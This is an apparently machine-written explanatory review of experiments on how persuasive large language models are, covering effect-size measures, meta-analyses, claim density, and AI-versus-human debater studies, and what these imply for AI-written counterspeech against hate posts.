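# When AI persuasion works and when it does not: how the effect of language models varies by task, audience and setting, and what this means for AI-written counterspeech

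## How persuasion is measured, and what counterspeech tries to do

AI persuasion is the use of machine-written text to change what people believe, favour, plan or do. Most recent research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue fluently on almost any subject and answer objections as they arise. Political scientists study these models as possible tools for campaigning and propaganda. Others hope to use them to counter conspiracy theories and online abuse. One proposal is to have the models write counterspeech, which responds directly to hateful posts without removing them.

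The evidence from these uses is mixed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and was more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested a language model's replies to hateful posts on Twitter/X and found no clear benefit.

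The two studies differ in most respects. The policy conversations took place in a paid study, lasted a median of 14 minutes and ended with a rating. The Twitter/X users got a single unsolicited public reply from a stranger, and the researchers judged success by what those users posted afterwards. The studies also used different generations of language models. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and telling them apart requires attention to what each study measured.

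### How a persuasion experiment works

In the first of their policy studies, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy statements. They then randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to a control group that talked with a chatbot about a non-political subject. Afterwards, each participant rated their statement again.

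Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, stubbornness, prior knowledge and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance. The control conversation accounts for changes in answers that happen without any argument, as when people have second thoughts or read the statement differently the second time. The rating beforehand is not essential, but it removes much of the noise that comes from people starting in different places, so researchers can detect a smaller effect with the same number of participants.

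The persuasive effect is the difference in outcome between people assigned to persuasion and people assigned to the control. The same effect can be reported as several different numbers. In this invented example, 400 people rate a plan to make city buses free. Half chat with a bot that argues for the plan, and half chat with a bot that talks about gardening. Both groups start at an average rating of 50. Afterwards, the persuasion group averages 58 and the control group averages 51.

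- In percentage points (pp), the effect is 58 − 51 = 7 pp. The persuaded group rose by 8, but the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion.
- In standard deviations (SD), the effect depends on how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the SD is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD.
- In a yes-or-no count, 61% of the first group and 51% of the gardening group might come out in favour, a difference of 10 pp.

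The SD lets researchers compare a 100-point scale with a five-point one, but it also depends on how much people's opinions vary. Among people who mostly agree, the SD might be only 14, and the same 7 points would then become 0.5 SD. The two figures in pp differ because an average includes every small movement, whereas a yes-or-no count changes only when people switch sides. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a real example of how the figure depends on the measure. One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 SD. That equalled 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, and 21 pp when the researchers recoded one question as a vote for or against.

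The measured effect also depends on what a study compares the AI with. Compared with the control conversation, the elite debaters had an effect of 8.3 pp and the AI had one of about 13 pp, a lead of 4.6 pp. Treating that lead as the AI's whole persuasive effect would understate the effect by almost two thirds.

### Survey experiments, field experiments and averages

A survey experiment is a randomized study in which researchers pay participants to read a message or hold a conversation. It measures the effect of a message once it has someone's attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 76,977 participants, who received a fixed fee for at least two exchanges with the model.

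A field experiment keeps random assignment but takes place where people act in ordinary life, such as on a social media platform. Some studies fall in between. Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks, but they had built the platform and paid for a weekly quota of conversations.

Outside a survey, many people never see the message meant for them. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a message, including on people who never see it. In the main arm of the eight-week study, the chatbot was instructed to argue quietly against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, but for 40% of users it never did. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD. If the instruction had no effect on those users, the effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 SD. That is still only a sixth of the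 effect of the single open conversation, so the users who never discussed basic income explain only a small part of the difference between the two effects.

Every effect described so far is an average, which can hide heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect between people, studies or settings beyond what chance would produce. The AI's lead over human persuaders in the British conversations ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 pp across the ten policy issues, but chance would have produced some of that spread even if the true lead had been the same on every issue.

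A moderator is a feature of the message, listener or setting that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 listener characteristics and found two that moderated the AI's lead: how much people already agreed with the statement and how much they knew about the issue.

### Belief, attitude, intention, behaviour

Persuasion studies measure four kinds of outcome and call a change in any of them persuasion. A belief is something a person accepts as true, for instance that immigrants commit more crime than other people. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as dislike of immigrants. An intention is a plan, such as to stay out of arguments about immigration. Behaviour is what an observer can record the person doing.

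Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior can change separately. A man who has posted a false crime statistic may learn that it is false and still dislike the people it was about. He may resolve to be calmer, then post again the next evening when something angers him. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies published up to October 2025, reports that a conversation with a language model weakened people's belief that eating meat is necessary or natural but did not change their view that it is nice. Behavior can also change while opinions stay the same, as when someone deletes a hateful post because his employer might see it.

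Petitions offer a cleaner test because researchers can count who signs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants after a conversation whether they wished to sign a real petition. They counted only those who then went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked the button. In the first study, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. But across its 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). With only 15 data points, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result gives no good reason to expect that the version of the AI with the largest effect on attitudes would also produce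 the most signatures.

Many studies use an even less direct measure, which is how convincing readers find a message. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues cite, readers rated vaccination messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, higher for argument strength than official ones from the US health authorities. The ratings did not measure whether anyone went on to get vaccinated. Bär and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on AI-written counterspeech because much of it relied on surveys, and people who say they are willing to behave civilly do not necessarily do so.

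### What counterspeech is, and whom it is for

Hate speech attacks people for belonging, or seeming to belong, to a social group. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) defines counterspeech as any direct response to hate speech that seeks to undermine it. *Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) says the response must be deliberate and that it is appealing because it answers harmful expression with more expression, without removing anything.

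Interest in automating counterspeech comes from a shortage of people willing to do the work. Obermaier and colleagues cite a German study in which only 25% of those who had seen hate speech online had ever stepped in. Campaigners can send one generic reply to thousands of people who post hate speech, but it doesn't address what each person wrote. A language model can produce contextualized counterspeech, a reply written for a specific post, almost as quickly.

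A public reply can have three audiences: the person who wrote the post, the people it attacks, and bystanders who read the exchange. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, found that counterspeakers write for bystanders more often than for the poster. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Goals of Counterspeech*, some counterspeakers hope to win over spectators without strong beliefs, the "movable middle", while others want to embolden people who already agree but are afraid to say so. Replies written for the people under attack are meant to support them. A reply can therefore achieve its author's aim without affecting the poster, but a trial that tracks only posters would record it as a failure.

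Four strategies recur in the research. The invented replies below all answer a post that blames immigrants for a housing shortage.

| Strategy | Example of a reply | What it tries to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | "Some of the families you mean will read this tonight. Think how it lands." | The attitude to the people attacked |
| Warning of consequences | "Your name is on this account, and your boss can search for it." | Behaviour, through fear of a cost |
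| Appeal to norms | "People here manage to argue about rents without insults. Please do the same." | Behaviour, through the wish to fit in |
| Correction of facts | "The shortage began years before they arrived, when the city stopped building." | A belief |

A warning or an appeal to norms can change someone's behavior without changing their views. A factual correction works less directly, because the new belief must still change an attitude or a habit before other people notice a difference.

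Researchers classify counterspeech strategies differently. Bär and colleagues include reminders of social norms in their warning strategy, whereas Obermaier and colleagues put norms in a separate group and add two more groups, one for sanctions such as ridicule and one for support of the target. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, distinguish 25 strategies and note that papers on "empathy" often leave unclear whether the term means empathy with the victim or with the person posting. Two trials of "empathy" may therefore have tested quite different messages.

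### What would count as success

To measure the effect on the poster, Bär and colleagues tracked three behaviours over two weeks: whether users deleted the original post, how many hateful posts they wrote afterwards, and whether their language became less toxic, meaning less rude and hostile as scored by an automated tool. Schirch and colleagues would also count whether users edited the comment to remove the offending part.

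Each of these measures can mislead on its own, so they are most convincing when they move together. About 7% of the posters on Twitter/X who received no reply deleted their posts anyway, so a count of deletions can't show whether replies work without a control group. Deletion may also reflect regret or only caution. A fall in hateful posts may mean that the user has changed or is just posting less overall, and toxicity scores can drop when someone learns to phrase contempt politely.

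Views and likes are much easier to collect but less informative. Schirch and colleagues note that a reply can draw a large audience by making people laugh or making them angry, without changing how anyone behaves. Engagement with the hateful post itself is a better measure, though it shows the effect on readers rather than on the person who posted. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 AI-written replies under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Engagement fell by over 20% on tweets with at least ten views.

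### From delivery to lasting change

To change a poster's behaviour for good, a reply has to get through five steps:

1. **Delivered.** The reply reaches the person's screen. Filters, muted notifications or a closed app can stop it here.
2. **Read.** The person takes in what it says. Psychologists' models of persuasion treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate events.
3. **Accepted.** The person grants the point, whether that is a fact, a feeling for the target, a norm or a risk.
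4. **Acted on.** The person deletes the post, or writes differently next time.
5. **Lasting.** The new behaviour survives the following weeks.

Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose that replies are sent to 1,000 posters, 90% of the replies arrive, 60% of those are read, 10% of the readers accept the point, half of these act on it, and a third of the changes last. Nine people end up with a lasting change in behavior. A survey experiment with the same message would ensure that nearly everyone received and read it, measure only acceptance, and report 100 people persuaded out of 1,000. Both figures would be correct. Follow-ups in surveys are rare, and their results differ. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained after a month. In another experiment, cited by Noels and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 weakened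 people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect persisted two months later.

The multiplication works only if a failed reply does no harm. But a reply can backfire and move the poster in the opposite direction from the one intended. If replies provoke even a few more people than they persuade, the total effect is negative.

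## How much results differ from study to study

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies and estimates how much they differ, which is called heterogeneity. For predicting how well AI will persuade in a new use such as counterspeech, the heterogeneity matters at least as much as the average. If AI persuaded people about equally well everywhere, the average would be a good guess, but the guess gets worse the more the results vary.

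### An average close to zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models persuade people better than humans do. They searched five databases for work published up to 22 May 2025 and found 112 distinct papers. Seven qualified because they compared AI and human persuasion directly and reported enough statistics to compute an effect. These seven studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates, because some contained more than one usable comparison.

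The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted every estimate to Hedges' g, which is the difference between the AI group and the human group in SDs, slightly corrected for small samples. A positive g means the AI did better. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 28, as in the earlier example about free buses, 0.02 is about half a point.

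The 12 estimates differ partly by chance, because each study sampled different people. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 75.97%.

I² is a proportion, though, so a high value doesn't have to mean large differences. If the studies were enormous, chance would contribute so little that even trivial real differences would push I² towards 100%. A rough calculation from the sample sizes and the published interval puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.1. A new study of the same kind could therefore easily find AI ahead of humans or behind them by up to 0.2 SD, or five to six points on that 100-point scale. This range is uncertain because it is based on only 12 estimates.

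The range also comes from a narrow set of studies. All of them recruited participants from online panels, mostly in the United States. Two of the estimates are based on ratings of how effective a vaccination message seemed, and only one measures behaviour, in this case compliance in a quiz. None of the studies tested what people do on a social media platform, so the effects of counterspeech could vary more than this range suggests.

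### A tie with humans can hide a large effect

An AI can tie with a human persuader because both succeed or because both fail. An experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) shows the difference. It tested arguments that immigrants who are in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the policy, and others talked with a chatbot that argued for it.

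Compared with the unrelated video, the advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points, a difference of 6.8 points. If the chatbots had only matched the advocate, a meta-analysis like that of Hölbling and colleagues would have recorded an effect of zero, even though the conversations would have raised support by 13.5 points. The 6.8-point difference does not isolate the AI's skill either, because the chatbots held conversations of several turns while the advocate appeared in a short video.

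The same distinction applies to counterspeech. An organisation choosing between volunteers and a language model needs to know how the two compare. If it is still deciding whether to reply at all, it needs to know how replying compares with not replying, and a finding that AI and volunteers do equally well would not help.

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), an older and much larger review of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, also found that AI matched humans overall. The two did not differ significantly in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. The results also varied with the AI's role and the experimental setting. The review covered many kinds of AI communicator, including virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and it appeared in August 2023,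 before most experiments on language models. Because the older and newer reviews mostly averaged results for different technologies, their agreement is only weak support for either.

Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's *AI Trials Observatory* (November 2026) is a living review, updated as new trials appear, of randomized trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its estimate that, across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. This estimate measures the effect of the AI itself, so it doesn't conflict with the much smaller average g of 0.02, which measures how much more persuasive AI was than humans.

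The 0.45 SD effect is also an effect on belief, and on only one type of belief. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarizes another review, which pooled 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-made misinformation. More recent studies in that review report that people find AI-written text more accurate and credible, which is a different outcome from belief.

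### Asking "when" instead of "if"

Since the average is near zero and the results differ, researchers now ask when AI persuades. The phrase "when, not if" comes from the title of a short 2024 article by Teeny and Matz, *We need to understand "when" not "if" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. The article concerned messages tailored to the recipient, but Hölbling and colleagues cite it for the more general point that findings on AI persuasion are inconsistent.

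*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is sometimes cited alongside the previous work. It covers how well humans and AI perform together. That matters to a campaigner who plans to edit a model's drafts, but it is not evidence that AI's persuasive effect varies between uses.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether results depended on the language model, the format (a one-off message or a conversation) or the subject. None of the three was statistically significant on its own. When the researchers put them all into one statistical model, they accounted for 81.93% of the variance between studies, and several individual factors became significant. Results seemed to favour AI more in conversations than in one-off messages, and more on health topics than on politics.

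Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, treats this result as an explanation. He writes that most of the variation came down to these three factors and that this is why newer studies of live conversations find AI pulling ahead. The data are too thin for that. Here is what the seven studies tested:

| Language model | One-off messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Health, politics, propaganda | None |
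| GPT-4 | Health | Politics |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | None | Politics, a quiz |

GPT-4 was the only language model tested in both formats, but its one-off messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the joint model therefore relies on the difference between health and politics in studies of GPT-3 and assumes that it would be the same for GPT-4. One of the two GPT-4 conversation estimates was also unusually high, which Hölbling and colleagues attribute to personalization.

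The 12 estimates cover just seven combinations of model, format and subject, and the joint model has six adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, it can overfit, meaning that it fits chance variation in the data as well as any real pattern. In an ordinary regression on 12 data points, five predictors of random noise would explain 5/11, or 45%, of the variance on average. Meta-analysts calculate explained variance differently and make some allowance for this, but with so few studies their figure is still very imprecise. Hölbling and colleagues warn that overfitting may explain the result.

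The individual coefficients also change a great deal in the joint model. One-off messages trailed conversations by 0.05 SD in the analysis of format alone, but by 0.49 SD in the joint model. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 went from slightly behind GPT-4 to 0.22 SD ahead of it. The joint model would predict a 0.66 SD lead for GPT-3 over humans in a conversation about health, well above its prediction for GPT-4, but no study in the set had tested GPT-3 or GPT-4 in such a conversation.

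### Testing several models in the same experiment

Randomly assigning people to different models is a better way to find out whether the choice of model matters. Chen and colleagues did this in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first ran in August 2025 and the second ran that November, with newer versions of most of the models. The conversations were about college fees for immigrants and a $15 minimum wage, and a typical one had seven turns.

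Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The joint statistical model of Hölbling and colleagues had estimated Claude to be 0.24 SD less persuasive than GPT-4. This isn't a strict test of their model because the Claude and GPT versions differ, but the model is of little use for forecasting if its ranking doesn't hold for the next generation.

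The effect varied more with the side the chatbot argued than with the model used. All four chatbots had a larger effect when arguing for a policy than against it, by 9 to 14 pp, while the best and worst models were 7 pp apart. But the sides were not randomly assigned in November, because the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The chatbots may argue better for these policies, or the policies' opponents may have been easier to persuade.

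Effects also vary within the work of a single team. In one study by Velez and colleagues, an open conversation about basic income moved registered voters by 0.36 SD. In their separate survey experiment on the same subject, with participants from the online panel Prolific, a conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and one with Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that people who received no warning about AI persuasion moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side. Results differed so much between issues and studies that the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 0.5 to 16.3.

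Chen and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told the chatbot either to persuade (the plain prompt) or to persuade with facts and evidence (the information prompt). In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that the information prompt was the most persuasive of eight, with an effect 2.26 pp larger than a plain prompt's. Chen and colleagues reused it in their first experiment, but found no overall advantage for an information prompt in either experiment. The table gives the effect of each combination in pp, averaged over the subjects.

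| Language model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| **November 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

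GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt, so a ranking of models holds only for a particular set of instructions. The losses for the two GPT models are better established than the gains for Claude and Grok because the losses were larger. In August, chance could easily have produced a difference of one or two points, and the margins of error in November were wider still.

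To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing more sources and numbers was not associated with more attitude change, which fits the information prompt's disappointing results. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. Rebutting the participant was associated with less change. But these strategies could be results of successful or failed persuasion as easily as causes of it. A chatbot may suggest a petition because someone has already been persuaded, or keep rebutting them because they haven't. Researchers would have to assign the strategies at random to distinguish causes from results.

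## Conversation, length and the amount of information

Other experiments have randomly varied the length and speed of the AI's replies and whether they contain facts. The best-supported explanation so far for AI's persuasiveness is that a language model can produce many relevant factual claims within seconds, and can keep doing so as the other person raises new points. Researchers measure this with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 9% last year" would count as a claim, while "everyone deserves a home" would not.

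### Facts as a persuasion strategy

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. The participants were British adults, whose conversations with the models averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Some participants read a single 200-word message instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 pp more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation added 3.6 pp. A message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The comparison doesn't show why conversations were more persuasive, because they add words, facts, answers to objections and time spent on the subject all at once.

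Comparing the prompts is more informative. The information prompt's effect was 27% larger than the plain prompt's. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion.

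The team also tried post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on text. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of two open-source Llama models, but only 0.6 pp to the effect of commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

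The reward model also added claims, but only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.3 pp, so the reward model probably selected for something besides the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the differences in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the three experiments, and 75% among the commercial models.

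The extra claims were less reliable. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But for the March 2025 GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in both experiments that tested it. The team estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 percentage points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

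False claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims than with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. They would still be a serious problem for counterspeech that corrects facts, since a campaign against false crime statistics could hardly use a prompt under which 38% of the model's claims were wrong.

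### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the volume of information matters this much, AI should have an advantage over people, who need time to think and type. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with four groups of human persuaders over three studies, without telling participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

- **Crowd workers.** The AI's effect was 8.2 pp larger than that of 132 people from an online panel.
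- **Tournament winners.** It was 5.6 pp larger than that of 87 people who had come out on top in a persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants.
- **Elite debaters.** It was 4.6 pp larger than that of 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.
- **Professional canvassers.** It was 5.9 pp larger than that of 19 fundraisers from a British firm, who typically had some 10,000 conversations behind them.

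The best performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap. A more obvious difference is that the AI wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

Some of that difference may have come from the rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but the debaters also had to type out any answers they had prepared. A campaign office that could paste in stock answers might be faster.

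### Slowing the AI down

The second study tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. First, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

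The researchers also created a constrained AI that worked at the debaters' pace. They delayed each message by an average of 92 seconds and set a target length of 51 words, both taken from the debaters' performance in the first study. The models often missed the word target, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to bring the running average back toward it. The final average was 55 words.

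| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | |

The debaters' claim counts are estimated from the 54% increase. Their gap before coaching is 6.0 pp here because it uses only the AI conversations from the first study, whereas the 4.6 pp above comes from an analysis that pools all three studies.

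The constrained AI had almost as many turns as the unconstrained one (6.4 compared with 6.5), but it could say much less in each. It made about 12 claims instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 pp smaller. This removed its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Constrained replies contained more claims per word, but the conversations contained less information in total. Multiplying words by turns gives roughly 1,900 words for an unconstrained conversation, with one claim for every 52 words, and about 350 words for a constrained one, with one claim for every 29. The higher density did not make up for the smaller number of claims.

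Participants got one version or the other at random, so the constraint must have caused the loss. The constraint changed both length and speed, though, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply may have bored people, but their ratings suggest that boredom wasn't the main reason. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell by six or seven. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility that long, fast messages give people less chance to think of counterarguments.

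### Why a close correlation is not proof

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions from the first two studies, each one a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. They plotted each condition's average number of claims against its average persuasive effect. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variance in effect across the conditions (R² = 0.89), and it fitted about as well for the human groups and the AI versions separately.

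The scale for claims was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as the same step as going from 20 to 40, and each further claim adds less than the one before. The constrained AI's result fits this pattern. Making 25 fewer claims reduced its effect by 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim, compared with 0.30 pp per claim in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where conversations had far fewer claims.

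Each point averages at least 179 conversations, which removes most of the differences between individuals, so an R² of 0.89 does not mean that claims explain 89% of whether a particular person changes their mind. The conditions also differed in more than their claims. Debaters know more facts than crowd workers, but they are also better at choosing an argument and putting it clearly. If those skills alone explained the differences in persuasion, more skilled groups would still make more claims and the points could fall on the same line. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together, which makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out skill.

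One comparison in the table does not fit well with the idea that more claims make a message more persuasive. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims, or the rest of what they wrote, must have been more persuasive.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, the data don't show how. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The count of all claims predicted persuasion better than the count of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 and 0.75), and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

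Chen and colleagues' results are harder to square with a simple rule that more facts persuade more. Their information prompts brought no overall gain, and one nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Newer models may already supply so many facts that asking for more has little effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.0 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* with the same persuasion prompt. That could explain why asking for more information stopped helping, but not why it made GPT-5 less persuasive.

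### Taking the facts out

A more direct test is to forbid the AI to use facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this with conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. American participants described a theory they believed and why, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the standard version, GPT-4 answered with evidence and counterarguments over three messages, and average confidence fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

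Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. The no-facts instructions ruled out both evidence and reasoned argument, so the experiment shows that the two together matter, but not how much each contributes.

It also gives a reason to doubt that more information is always better. In another version, the model kept its answers short, which cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18. Confidence fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval includes the possibility that shorter answers made the fall smaller, but by no more than about 1.5 points.

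This is compatible with the result for the constrained AI. The short answers still averaged almost 200 words each and arrived at full speed, and they made only a third fewer claims, compared with two-thirds fewer for the constrained AI. The task also differed, because people had already written down why they believed the theory and the model could address those reasons from its first message. Someone with three reasons for a belief may need only a good answer to each, and more answers may add little.

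In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues compared the full conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. The conversation lowered confidence by 13.1 points and the message by 10.3, relative to a chat about an unrelated subject. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%).

### Single messages and short conversations

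*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found a clear advantage for conversation, but an earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), did not. The earlier study tested whether active engagement makes people easier to persuade. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory in psychology, people who think an argument through tend to change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. A conversation should encourage that kind of thinking because people have to respond.

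The researchers ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration and one on how schools handle controversial subjects, with about 1,800 Americans in each. Participants read a general message, read a message written to suit their background, or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, the model argued its case. In the other, a motivational interview, the model asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves, under instructions not to introduce new arguments.

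Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither kind of conversation clearly beat the general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of roughly 2 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

The information account can explain this. Argyle and colleagues summarized the main argument that each participant received and found that the content was much the same in all the conditions. Their conversations let people respond but didn't give them a very different case, and the interview offered no new arguments. The exchanges also lasted a few minutes at most, whereas those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* averaged nine minutes. So a conversation may help mainly because it makes room for more information. This is an inference from two sets of experiments with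 different models, subjects and countries. A direct test would compare a conversation with a single message containing the same claims.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found no difference between formats in a Hebrew-language experiment with 200 people. Participants changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after chatting with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, compared with 18.4% after reading paragraphs the bot had written. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of the size found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. It also had no control group to show how many answers people would have changed anyway.

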